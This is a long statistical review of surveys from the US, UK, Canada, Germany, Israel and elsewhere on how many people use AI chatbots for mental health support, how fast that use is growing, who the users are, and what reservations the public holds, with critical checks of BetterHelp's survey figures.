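The best independent poll, by the American health policy research organization KFF (2026), found that 16% of US adults had turned to AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, close to BetterHelp's US figure of 15%. Other estimates range from 2.7% of English school students to 63% of adults in 18 countries, largely because researchers asked different people different questions. The few surveys that repeated a question found growth, but none found that use had doubled across the whole population it covered.

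### Adults in the United States

KFF surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026, finishing four days before BetterHelp began. Most belonged to a panel that the polling firm SSRS had recruited by inviting people at randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers, rather than letting them sign up on their own. KFF found another 324 people through randomly generated prepaid cell phone numbers. It held 166 of the interviews by phone, which brings in some people who would never fill in an online form. It also weighted the answers by how often people use the internet, a trait that could easily distort an online panel's answers about AI. The margin of error is three points, so the true share probably lies between 13% and 19%.

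KFF's figure may match BetterHelp's partly by chance. KFF asked about "information or advice", so a person who looked up the symptoms of panic disorder counts as a user. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they would with a companion. If BetterHelp's respondents took "support" to mean that kind of conversation, its 15% looks high. If they understood it as broadly as KFF's phrase, the figures are consistent, since KFF's 16% for the past year falls between BetterHelp's 15% for current use and its 17% for any use so far.

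A third American survey had a similar result. In December 2025 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 1,000 registered voters online. According to *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools* in Becker's Behavioral Health, about 30% had used a self-guided digital tool for their mental health, and nearly half of those, or about 15% of all respondents, had used a general chatbot. The share who had used any kind of AI could be higher, since some of the mental health apps others had tried may contain it.

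Two other surveys found higher rates of use. Pennic's *Rula State of Mental Health Report 2026* (2026) reports that Rula, a BetterHelp competitor, surveyed 2,037 adults and found that over 20% had used chatbots for mental health support. George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) reports that in a survey for the university, a much larger share, 53.6%, said they use AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and 15% said they do so every day. That survey had 507 respondents, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

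The 53.6% is hard to believe as a share of all American adults. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, in which one in four used AI for physical or mental health information. KFF's figure for physical and mental health combined was 32%. Some people may use a chatbot to calm down without thinking of it as health information, but KFF also found that only 39% of adults actively use AI several times a week for any purpose.

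### Adults in other countries

One of the more careful estimates comes from *The Role of Virtual Services and AI in Mental Health Care* (Abbott, Kalenteridis and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an online survey of 3,519 adults in Canada in February 2026. Respondents reported whether they had used any AI tools in the past 12 months "to get advice or support for your mental health", with a chatbot and an automated mood tracker among the examples. Of those surveyed, 9% had done so intentionally, and another 4% had used a mental health tool without knowing whether it contained AI. The report's headline figure of one in seven Canadians (14% after rounding) includes both groups.

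In Germany, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 500 people aged 18 to 75 on 27 and 28 March 2026. Ipsos' *Jeder vierte Nutzer fühlt sich von KI-Bots besser verstanden als von Mitmenschen* (2026) reports that 57% had used a chatbot for personal matters, and that 30% of those users had consulted one about mental health. The questionnaire gave self-diagnosis, therapy conversations and anxieties as examples of mental health topics. Together, the two figures imply that about 17% of adults had used a chatbot for mental health. This estimate is based on only about 85 people, but it suggests German use is roughly in line with BetterHelp's American and British figures.

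BetterHelp's figure of 15% for Britain has less support from other surveys. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reported a far higher share in late 2025. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lists that result as 37% of 2,000 people aged 16 and over. The insurer AXA's figure for Britain is higher still, at 46%. No British survey here used a random sample of adults, so it is unclear which figure is closest to the truth. BetterHelp's own results by age group point to about 21%, which also suggests 15% may be too low.

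The 46% comes from a survey of 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries, which Ipsos carried out for AXA in January and February 2026. AXA's *2026 Mind Health Report* (2026) reports that more than six in ten already use AI for mental health questions. *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) gives the exact figure as 63%.

### Teenagers and young adults

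The two best American surveys of young people come from one research team. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, in which 13.1% said they had ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was 19.2% in November 2025, when the team surveyed 1,009 people of the same ages.

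Both samples came from panels that recruit households at random. About half of the young people invited to the first survey responded, as did 58% of those invited to the second.

The team did not publish a figure for everyone under 18, but it can be calculated. In the first survey, 13.1% of all respondents had used AI this way. The share was 22.2% among 18- to 21-year-olds, who made up 37% of the weighted sample. The share among 12- to 17-year-olds was therefore (13.1 − 0.37 × 22.2) / 0.63, or about 8%. The same calculation gives about 16% for the second survey.

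The reported share was much lower in England. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 662 of 24,132 students, or 2.7%, had used AI platforms for mental health support in the past year. The students, mostly aged 11 to 18, answered at school between February and May 2025, a period that overlapped with the first American survey.

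The English sample is very large but not random. Local authorities invited the schools in their area, and most participating schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Of the 32,102 students who agreed to take part, a quarter stopped before reaching the question about AI. The sample's size does not correct for which schools joined or which students stopped early.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists BetterHelp's US figure beside the others. If a source does not state the time period, its figure could cover anything from a single attempt years ago to regular use.

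| Survey | Sample | Date | What counted as use | Period | Result and base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp, US | 2,000 adults, probably an opt-in panel | Mar 2026 | AI for mental health support | Current | 15% of adults |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, random | Feb–Mar 2026 | Information or advice on mental health or emotional wellbeing | Past year | 16% of adults |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, in Becker's Behavioral Health | 1,000 US registered voters, online | Dec 2025 | A general chatbot as a mental health tool | Ever | About 15% of voters (calculated) |
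| Rula, in Pennic | 2,037 US adults | Published Apr 2026 | Chatbots for mental health support | Ever | Over 20% of adults |
| George Mason University | 507 US adults | Dec 2025 | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | Not stated | 53.6% of respondents |
| Abbott and colleagues | 3,519 Canadian adults, online | Feb 2026 | Advice or support for mental health | Past 12 months | 9% of adults, or 14% with the unsure |
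| Ipsos | 500 adults in Germany, online | Mar 2026 | Mental health as a personal matter | Ever | 30% of users, about 17% of adults |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over | Oct–Nov 2025 | Chatbots for mental health support | Not stated | 37% of respondents |
| AXA | 19,000 adults in 18 countries | Jan–Feb 2026 | Mental health questions | Not stated | 63% of adults |
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21, random | Feb–Mar 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | Ever | 13.1% of all respondents |
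| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, random | Nov 2025 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% of all respondents |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, not random | Feb–May 2025 | AI platforms as a source of mental health support | Past year | 2.7% of students |

### Why the results differ

The surveys' figures differ partly because some are percentages of all adults and others are percentages of AI users. Suppose 60% of adults use AI and a third of those users seek help with their mental health. That is 20% of all adults (0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20), so the headlines "one in three" and "one in five" could both be correct. A reader who skips the first question of the German survey could easily mistake its 30% for the share of all Germans.

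Bodner and colleagues combine results from 19 surveys conducted since the beginning of 2024 and estimate that about 27% of AI users have used AI for mental health support. But several of those results, including KFF's 16%, are shares of all adults or all teenagers, while others are shares of AI users only. Because the 27% mixes these groups, multiplying it by the share of adults who use AI would not give a reliable figure for the population.

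Some of the lowest published figures count conversations instead of people. According to Bodner and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic found that 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", a category that includes emotional support, coaching and companionship. The share of users who have such conversations could be much larger. Someone who has 50 conversations a month, one of them about anxiety, would count as a user in a survey, but only 2% of their conversations would count as affective in Anthropic's analysis.

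The period a survey asks about also makes a large difference. Among the American 12- to 21-year-olds surveyed in November 2025, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, but only about 8% did so at least once a month. The gap is even wider in AXA's results. The Daily Tribune's *More Filipinos turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) gives a global average of 21% for people who regularly use AI to manage their mental health, which is a third of the 63% who use it for mental health questions.

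Younger adults are much more likely to use AI for mental health information, but differences in the ages of those surveyed cannot account for the highest results. KFF found that 28% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had used it this way, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. A sample with too many young adults would therefore overstate total use. But even a survey of only adults under 30 would have found 28% by KFF's measure, about half of George Mason University's figure for adults of all ages.

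At the time of the English survey, the American share for ages 12 to 17 was about 8%, three times the English share. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap. In the English survey, students said which sources of mental health support they had used, from a list that included information websites, AI platforms and specialist services. A 15-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam may not consider that mental health support, but would probably answer yes to the American question, which was about advice when feeling nervous. Okechukwu and colleagues think their approach may have produced a more conservative estimate.

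A British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 by the online safety organization Internet Matters shows a similar effect. Bodner and colleagues report that 23% sought advice from chatbots but only 3% sought emotional help or therapy. They used the 23% to calculate their average for young people. The 3% is almost the same as the English school result.

The type of sample also seems to matter, although its effect is hard to isolate. In the review, surveys that verified respondents' identities averaged 19%, and the rest averaged 35.8%. Only five surveys verified identities, and their results were 5%, 12%, 15%, 16% and 47%. The 47% result comes from a survey of 107 members of the public in early 2024, and without it the average would be 12%. The review counts the first American youth survey as unverified, despite its random recruitment, because the researchers did not specify how they checked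 identities.

Commercial panels can produce high figures for frequent use. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, about a third of a commercial panel aged 18 to 49 used AI more than once a week to discuss and manage mental health concerns. That share is higher than KFF's figure for use over a whole year among adults under 30. The best-supported figure for US adults is about 15% or 16%, because KFF used a random sample and the Bipartisan Policy Center's survey found nearly the same result.

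### How fast is use growing?

Measuring growth requires asking comparable samples the same question at two dates. Comparing unrelated surveys can suggest trends that aren't real. For example, SurveyMonkey found in late 2024 that 23% of American Millennials used AI for emotional or mental health support. KFF's figure for ages 30 to 49, a group that includes most Millennials, was 18% in early 2026, but this difference isn't good evidence that use fell.

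Two pairs of mental health surveys from 2024 to 2026 nearly meet the standard. KFF has a third pair, but it covers all kinds of health information. The last column shows the 12-month ratio, assuming use grew at a constant rate.

| Group and measure | First result | Second result | Ratio | Ratio per 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 12–21, ever used AI for mental health advice | 13.1% (Feb–Mar 2025) | 19.2% (Nov 2025) | 1.47 | about 1.7 |
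| Canadian adults, used AI for mental health support | 8% (Aug 2025) | 9% (Feb 2026) | 1.13 | about 1.3 |
| US adults, use AI monthly for any health information | 17% (June 2024) | 29% (May 2026) | 1.71 | about 1.3 |

None of the three pairs shows a doubling. BetterHelp's ratios of 1.67 for the United States and 1.50 for the United Kingdom are within the range of yearly rates in the table.

#### American teenagers and young adults

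The youth surveys show the fastest growth, though news coverage exaggerated it. Powell's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports an increase of 60% in a year, but the published percentages give 47% in eight or nine months. Powell probably compared the rounded fractions, since going from one in eight to one in five is a rise of exactly 60%. Powell also gives the number of participants as 1,727, which is how many people the researchers invited. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) confirms that the sample was the 1,009 who answered.

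With samples of this size, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.2 to 1.8, without adjusting for weighting. So the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a true doubling is also unlikely.

The two surveys differed, however. The researchers added "stressed" to the list of feelings in the second one, which may have brought in students who worry about exams but would not call themselves sad, angry or nervous. They also recruited from two panels for the first survey and one for the second. 12- to 14-year-olds, who use AI least for this purpose, made up 30% of the first weighted sample but only 20% of the second. If the second sample had had the same age mix as the first, its result would have been about 18% instead of 19.2%, and the ratio would have been about 1.4.

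Among 12- to 17-year-olds alone, the implied rise from 8% to 16% is the only doubling in these surveys, but correcting for the same shift toward older teenagers lowers the ratio to just under 1.9. The extra word in the question could account for some of the remaining increase. Among 18- to 21-year-olds, the share barely changed, from 22.2% to 24.1%, but the first survey included only 147 people of that age, so the comparison could have missed a much larger change.

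Nearly all of the growth between the two surveys came from young people who sought such advice from AI less than once a month. Their share of all respondents rose from about 4.5% to 11%. Regular use did not measurably grow. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, or 8.6% of all respondents. In the second, 42.8% of a larger group of users did, or 8.2% of all respondents.

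#### Canadian adults

Canadian use grew slowly, if at all. Mental Health Research Canada's *Findings of Poll 25* gives the share as 8% of 4,666 adults in August 2025. The same organization and polling firm produced the February 2026 survey, and the question labels in the later report suggest that the wording stayed the same. If rounding is ignored, the 95% range for the ratio of the February share to the August share is roughly 1.0 to 1.3. Six months is a short interval, but even at the top of that range, the share would less than double in a full year if the same growth continued.

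A broader count gives nearly the same result. Mental Health Research Canada's *Who's Using AI for Mental Health Support in Canada?*, which also covers the August poll, reports use of 17% among racialized Canadians (those who are neither white nor Indigenous) and 11% among everyone else. Both figures are above the 8% total, so they probably include people who were unsure whether their tool used AI. In February the figures were 23% and 12%. If the two groups made up the same shares of the population in both polls, total use rose from about 12% to 14%, a ratio of just under 1.2. Most of that growth was among racialized Canadians.

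#### Health information in general

KFF's longer trend covers almost two years but does not separate mental from physical health. In its 2024 poll, KFF found that 17% of adults used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice. By May 2026 the share was 29%, in a poll of 2,480 adults (KFF, 2026). The later question covered "AI tools or chatbots", which is slightly broader and may have added a little to the increase.

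KFF describes this rise as "nearly doubling", although the ratio is only 1.71. The German news report's claim could have started as a similar description of BetterHelp's American figures, with the word "nearly" later dropped.

No two surveys here, other than BetterHelp's own, show how the use of AI for mental health changed among all adults in the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany. KFF would need to repeat its early 2026 question to measure growth in the United States. For Germany, Ipsos reported only a March 2026 result. By that measure, use would have doubled in a year only if about 8% or 9% of German adults had consulted a chatbot about their mental health by March 2025.

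## Who turns to AI, and for what?

Young adults and people in psychological distress are the most likely to use AI for their mental health. BetterHelp's respondents mostly used it for everyday problems such as anxiety, money and work. Studies in Germany and Israel support the link with distress, but their results differ on whether men or women use AI more. Most users in these surveys feel that AI helps them, but this doesn't establish that their mental health improved.

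### Age and sex

BetterHelp's US edition reports that 24% of Millennials (roughly ages 30 to 45 in 2026) have used AI for mental health support, compared with a national average of 17%. If Millennials made up 29% of the sample, as they did in 2025, the average for everyone else was about 14%. The edition has no matching figure for American Generation Z, so it is unclear whether Millennials are the generation most likely to use AI this way.

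BetterHelp reports that British use falls with age, from 35% in Generation Z and 32% among Millennials to 12% in Generation X and 7% among baby boomers. These shares are inconsistent with the British total, but the decline is believable because KFF found a similar one among Americans. The three-point gap between the two youngest groups could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on men is weaker. BetterHelp reports that 18% of American men turn to AI for mental health support, and suggests that they do so instead of seeking traditional therapy. The edition does not specify whether this figure covers men who have ever used AI this way or only those who currently do. If it covers all who have ever done so, 17% of Americans overall, then the share of women is about 16%, and a two-point gap between 1,000 men and 1,000 women is within the margin of error. If it covers only current users, 15%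 overall, then the share of women is about 12%, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

Some of these patterns may reflect who uses AI at all. HealthDay (2026) reported on a survey of 20,847 American adults in which daily use of AI for any purpose was more common among men and younger adults. Fordham University described a study of 675 American students in which using AI for things like schoolwork or planning a trip was one of the strongest predictors of asking it about mental health.

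### Problems and reasons

The top three reasons American users turned to AI were general anxiety, financial worries and work stress. In the United Kingdom, they were self-esteem issues, work stress and career decisions. Most of these are problems that people might otherwise discuss with a friend or a counselor. "General anxiety" is less clear, because it could mean nerves before a meeting or an anxiety disorder.

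In BetterHelp's survey, 54% of Americans who had used AI for mental health support said it was more affordable, and 47% valued its immediate support. Among British users, 45% considered AI more effective for talking through emotions, and 44% better for discussing their concerns without worrying about others' reactions. The American answers make sense in a country where many people pay for therapy themselves. But each edition highlights only two reasons, so British users may have valued the low cost just as much.

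These are opinions about AI's advantages, and may not be the reasons people opened a chatbot. They also seem to come from a BetterHelp question that compares AI with the hybrid of AI and a therapist on affordability, availability and other people's reactions. If so, "more affordable" means cheaper than the hybrid, not than a therapist alone.

### People with depression in Germany

People with a diagnosed illness may use chatbots differently from people who are worried about work. Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's *Jeder dritte jüngere Mensch mit Depression nutzt KI als Psycho-Coach* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,500 people aged 16 to 39 that the foundation calls representative. Of those with depression, 35% talk to AI about their illness, and 10% have long conversations with it, as they would with another person.

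Their most common reason, given by 56%, was to talk to someone about problems related to their depression. 46% hoped to get the illness under control themselves, 41% wanted encouragement and 40% looked for information about treatment.

Among these users, 85% found the conversations helpful, 92% found the AI understanding, and 65% felt something like closeness. Of those who had already had psychotherapy, 65% rated their experience with AI as better than therapy or just as good. *One in three younger people with depression uses AI for mental health*, an English summary by the European Alliance Against Depression, adds that 29% rated it better and 16% worse. People whose therapy had disappointed them may have been especially likely to try a chatbot, so these ratings are not a fair comparison of AI and therapy. The summary mistakenly gives 56% as the share of people with depression who discuss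 their illness with AI.

Of the same users, 57% found it oppressive to talk to a computer program, and 53% reported more thoughts of self-harm or suicide after using AI. Some 62% believed that AI had made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary.

If all these percentages refer to the same users, at least 38% found the conversations helpful and also had more thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards, because 85% and 53% add up to 138%. A person could find a conversation comforting while their depression was getting worse. Some respondents may also have agreed with almost every statement. The foundation's press release does not state how many respondents had depression or how the foundation identified them. If one in five did, only about 175 people would have rated their conversations with AI.

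In the whole sample, 65% had at some point talked to a chatbot about their own psychological problems as they would to a trusted friend or a therapist. The 35% covers only conversations about the illness itself, so it doesn't mean that people with depression use AI less than others. The 65% seems high, however. According to *Umfrage* (2026), a report on FinanzNachrichten, the polling company Forsa found that just over one in four young AI users in Germany take worries or personal questions to chatbots.

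The foundation returned to the subject in its yearly survey of attitudes to depression. idw's *Deutschland-Barometer Depression* (2026) describes the sample as 5,323 adults aged 18 to 69, surveyed in September 2026. AFP's *Depression* (2026) gives most of the results on AI:

| | April 2026 release | November 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 16–39 | 18–69 |
| People with depression who talk to AI | 35%, about their illness | 38%, about psychological problems |
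| Positive rating | 85% found it helpful | 59% of women and 55% of men benefited |
| Found it oppressive | 57% | 44% |
| More thoughts of self-harm or suicide | 53% | 17% of women, 35% of men |
| Saw professional care as unnecessary | 62% | 26% of women, 45% of men |

From the third row down, the figures appear to be shares of AI users with depression. AFP describes the 45% in the last row as a share of all men with depression, but only 41% of those men use AI for psychological problems.

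Among women with depression, 35% use AI for mental wellbeing. According to idw, men more often want a diagnosis or practical advice, while women more often want conversation and emotional support. Men were twice as likely as women to feel worse after consulting AI (16% versus 8%).

Age mattered less in this group than in BetterHelp's British results. Among people with depression, 40% of 18- to 29-year-olds used AI, compared with 17% of those in their sixties. For the average to reach 38%, people between 30 and 59 must have used AI about as often as the youngest group. Many middle-aged people may therefore use AI for their mental health only because they need help.

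### Distress among AI users in Israel

The psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues at Tel-Hai University in Israel examined the link with distress more directly. In November 2025 they surveyed 584 Israelis aged 18 to 70 through an online panel, all of whom had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar system in the past year, according to the Russian-language news report *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). Of these, 29.3%, or about 171 people, had asked AI at least once for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health. Gawel (2026) rounds this up in the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. The share of all adults would be lower, since the survey covered only AI users.

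The researchers measured distress with the DASS-21, a questionnaire of 21 statements about depression, anxiety and stress in the past week. Among people in severe distress, 47% had turned to AI for help. The abstract of *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint with the same sample size and results, also describes a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several traits. Distress was the main predictor of AI use. People who worry about rejection in close relationships also used AI more often, but mostly because they were more distressed. People who dislike depending on others used it less, even when they were distressed.

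In a second preprint, *The Relational Amplifier*, which probably covers the same 584 people, distress alone did not explain use. The people most likely to seek support from AI were highly distressed, tended to see AI as humanlike, and felt insecure about their relationship to it.

NEWSru.co.il reports that younger people and women were more likely to seek this kind of help. The result for women seems to conflict with the German and American figures, possibly because the Israeli sample contained only AI users. If more men than women use AI, men could have the higher rate among all adults even though women who use AI are more likely to ask it for support.

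### Does AI cause the distress?

Distress may lead people to use AI, so higher use among distressed people does not show that AI made them distressed. The Israeli researchers measured distress and AI use in a single survey, so they could not tell which came first. A respondent could have asked a chatbot for support months before the week that the DASS-21 covers.

The link between severe distress and seeking support from AI can look alarming when it is stated in reverse. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 AI users are in severe distress, and that 47% of them, or about 70 people, have asked AI for support. For 29.3% of all 1,000 users to have asked, about 223 of the other 850 must have done so too. Severe distress would then affect 24% of those who sought support from AI and 11% of those who did not. A journalist could correctly report that people who seek support from AI are twice as likely as other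 AI users to be severely distressed, even if AI had no effect on anyone.

A third factor could also produce the link. Someone who has lost a job may sleep badly, feel hopeless and have more time to talk to a chatbot. AI may still worsen some people's mental health, for example by replacing sleep or contact with friends, and both explanations could be true at once.

American studies have the same limitation. Fordham University reports that 18% of the 675 students had used AI for mental health purposes, and that the rate was roughly double among those with moderate or severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20,847 adults, linked greater use of AI in general to slightly more depressive symptoms. HMP Global Learning Network reports that, among people aged 45 to 64, daily users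 had 50% greater odds of at least moderate depression. If 20% of the comparison group were depressed, about 27% of daily users would be. Perlis and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, and concluded that researchers need to understand any causal link better.

To find out whether distress or AI use came first, researchers would have to measure people's distress before they start using AI and then follow them over time. To isolate the effect of AI, they would also need a similar group that doesn't use it, ideally chosen at random.

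### What users' own reports of benefit can show

In BetterHelp's survey, 81% of British users reported a positive impact. This is reasonable evidence that most of them liked the experience, because people are the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them. Scimex's *Young people are using AI for mental health advice* reports that an even higher share of users, 92.7%, found the advice helpful in the first American youth survey by McBain and colleagues.

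BetterHelp's American and British results are not comparable. In the US edition, BetterHelp reports that "at least 50%" saw a positive impact on issues like grief, stress and sleep, which seems to be the lowest result among several issues. The British 81% could be the result for one issue, an average, or the share of users who noticed a benefit on any issue. If 50% of users felt better about grief, 60% about stress and 55% about sleep, the share who felt better about at least one could be 81%.

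Neither figure shows that AI caused an improvement. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few weeks later whatever they did. A user who started talking to a chatbot after a breakup might credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Telling the two apart requires a comparison group, which is why clinical trials are better evidence of an effect.

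People who stopped using AI may also be missing from the results. For example, if 100 people try a chatbot and 30 stop because it does not help, 70 current users remain. If 57 of them report a benefit, a survey of current users will show that 81% benefited, although only 57% of those who tried the chatbot did. This problem may be small in the United States, where BetterHelp's figures suggest that few people had stopped.

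Feeling supported is also different from recovering. Chatbots tend to be affirming and agreeable, which can make a conversation pleasant without changing the problem that prompted it. In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan argue that even a fall in symptoms does not by itself show what kind of process took place.

The wording of the question also matters. "Helpful" is easier to agree with than "I benefited", which may partly explain why the German foundation's positive result was 85% in one survey and below 60% in the other. A symptom questionnaire would be more informative if the same people completed it before and after using AI. BetterHelp surveys different people each year, so its results cannot show whether any user's symptoms improved.

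## What reservations do people have about chatbots as therapy?

Nearly three quarters of the adults in BetterHelp's American and British surveys said they would never trust AI more than a human professional. In a stronger American survey by the Pew Research Center, adults were about twice as likely to say that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness or depression as to say that they help, though roughly three in ten were unsure. These reservations are compatible with growing use, because most respondents do not use AI for their mental health, and those who do may have practical reasons that don't require much trust.

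### What "never trust AI more" measures

In the US edition of BetterHelp's survey, 74% of respondents said they would never trust AI more than a licensed professional. In the UK edition, 72% said the same about a qualified professional. The two-point difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that Americans are more skeptical than Britons.

People with very different opinions could agree with this statement, including those who think chatbots are dangerous, those who trust a chatbot and a therapist equally, and those who trust neither. Because "never" also covers the future, the other 26% of Americans may include many who trust therapists more for now but can imagine changing their minds.

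The polling company YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* draws on two online surveys of about 1,100 American adults each, from March and April 2026. It reports that 55% consider AI worse than professionals at conducting therapy, 14% about equal and 10% better. If everyone who answered "worse" or "equal" also agreed with BetterHelp's statement, the result would be 69%, close to BetterHelp's 74%. YouGov asked about skill rather than trust, but the comparison suggests that BetterHelp's 74% could include a fair number of people who see little difference between AI and a therapist.

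BetterHelp's statement is also a poor measure of whether people would accept a chatbot in place of a counselor. YouGov asked Americans more directly how they would feel about working with an AI therapist instead of having an in-person visit. It found that 66% would be uncomfortable, including 49% who would be very uncomfortable, and 23% would be comfortable.

*Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) reports that 59% of UK adults, and 73% of those aged 55 and over, would never use a chatbot to talk about their mental health. YouGov ran the poll for Counselling Directory, a listing service for therapists, which has much the same interest in the result as BetterHelp. If this poll and the British finding that 72% of adults would never trust AI more than a professional are both accurate, at least 13% of adults (72 minus 59) would never trust AI more than a professional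 but have not ruled out talking to a chatbot.

People in the same country can seem much more open to AI when a survey question doesn't offer a human alternative. Neuroscience News' *Why Millions Are Turning to ChatGPT for Mental Health* describes a study of 31,000 adults in 35 countries, in which 41% of British adults were comfortable using ChatGPT as a mental health counselor. This is compatible with BetterHelp's 72% figure, which measures only relative trust.

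### Support for combining AI with human care

In the survey, 46% of Americans and 50% of Britons agreed that AI therapy services work best in combination with a medical professional's care. The margin of error is 2.2 points, so American support for this statement is probably below half, while British support could be above or below half. BetterHelp nevertheless interprets its results as "an appetite for a hybrid approach of AI and human therapy".

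Some of the people who did not agree may think AI works just as well alone, while others may want no AI in therapy at all. BetterHelp does not publish a breakdown. Agreeing is also ambiguous, because someone can believe that a chatbot is safer with a doctor involved without wanting either.

Many people distrust AI alone but don't think the combination works best, though BetterHelp presents the two views as going together. Among Americans, 74% would never trust AI more and 46% think the combination works best, so at least 28% hold the first view without the second. In the United Kingdom, the figure is at least 22%.

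In the US edition, 42% of Millennials view AI as a gateway or supplement to human care, which BetterHelp says is the highest share of any generation. This also weakens the claim, because it means no American generation had a majority with that view.

The wording of the main result also varies. On its American and British web pages, BetterHelp writes that AI tools "may be most effective" alongside a medical professional, but in the US and UK editions it writes that they "are most effective". The first version is easier to agree with, and without the questionnaire we can't tell which one respondents saw.

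Support may be higher when people choose for themselves than when they judge what works best. In the Australian study *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, 82 people chose the service they would ideally use in future. About 52% chose both AI and professionals, 27% only professionals and 20% only AI. The sample is so small that the margin of error for the 52% is about 11 points, so this isn't good evidence of a majority either.

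### Concerns in the United Kingdom and the EU

The UK edition is the only one in which BetterHelp reports specific worries about AI:

| Concern | United Kingdom | EU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdependence on AI, "i.e. loss of critical thinking" | 85% | 76% | 9 points |
| Loss of human connection | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| Surveillance | 71% | 66% | 5 points |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if BetterHelp's EU sample contained only 2,000 people, as many as it surveyed in Germany alone, the margin of error for the smallest difference would be about three points. But BetterHelp does not say which countries it counted as the EU or whether it adjusted for their size. People in different countries may also use agreement scales differently, so some of the gap could reflect how readily Britons agree with statements.

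BetterHelp introduces these results as evidence that British adults are "more cautious of AI", not of AI therapy specifically. A parent who worries that children let ChatGPT do their homework could agree with the item on critical thinking. The loss of human connection is more relevant to therapy, but it could equally describe automated customer service. Surveillance matters for therapy because clients reveal things they would not want an employer or advertiser to know. Practitioners' worries are more specific to mental health. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports that seven in ten practitioners in a British Psychological Society poll were concerned about clients' use of AI.

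BetterHelp adds that Britons turn to AI more often than people in the EU despite these concerns. Its figures for work stress, money and relationships range from 49% to 80%, so they must be shares of AI users, not of all adults. They show what users ask about, but not how common use is or whether the people with concerns are the same people who use AI.

### Did reservations "remain" high?

BetterHelp has published no earlier result on trust in AI, so no published trend from the survey supports the word "remain" in the headline of *Trotz hoher Nachfrage*.

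YouGov's American results provide a partial substitute. The share who were very concerned that AI could make mental health problems worse rose from 35% in June 2025 to 43% by spring 2026. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 29% to 45%. Yet the share of that age group who said they would be comfortable with an AI therapist also rose, from 23% in August 2025 to 37% in 2026.

The samples are opt-in and the groups of young adults are small, so the exact changes are uncertain, but both changes seem too large to be due to chance alone. Young Americans may have become more worried about AI's effect on other people while growing more comfortable with it themselves, or some may have become more worried and others more comfortable.

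It is fair to say that reservations remain widespread in the United States, but checking the same claim for Germany would require an earlier figure.

### Pew's survey on help and harm

The most careful study of these attitudes is *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which reports Pew's survey of 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew recruits its panel mainly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. In this survey, 126 people answered by phone and the rest online. The margin of error for all adults is 1.8 percentage points.

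Pew invited members of its panel to this survey, and 86% of them took part. The response rate is 3% when counting everyone who declined or dropped out at an earlier stage. Pew therefore weighted the results to match the population on many traits, including age, education, race and how often people use the internet.

Respondents judged whether AI chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression and stress. They could also answer "neither" or "not sure". Each cell in the table gives the percentages for "hurt", "help" and "not sure", in that order.

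| Group | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39 / 19 / 27 | 36 / 17 / 33 | 29 / 22 / 31 |
| Ages 18–29 | 49 / 23 / 15 | 41 / 23 / 20 | 32 / 30 / 21 |
| Ages 30–49 | 40 / 23 / 25 | 36 / 20 / 30 | 28 / 25 / 29 |
| Ages 50–64 | 36 / 19 / 29 | 34 / 15 / 35 | 29 / 20 / 32 |
| Ages 65 and over | 32 / 11 / 40 | 32 / 8 / 46 | 27 / 13 / 44 |
| White | 43 / 16 / 28 | 39 / 14 / 34 | 31 / 19 / 33 |
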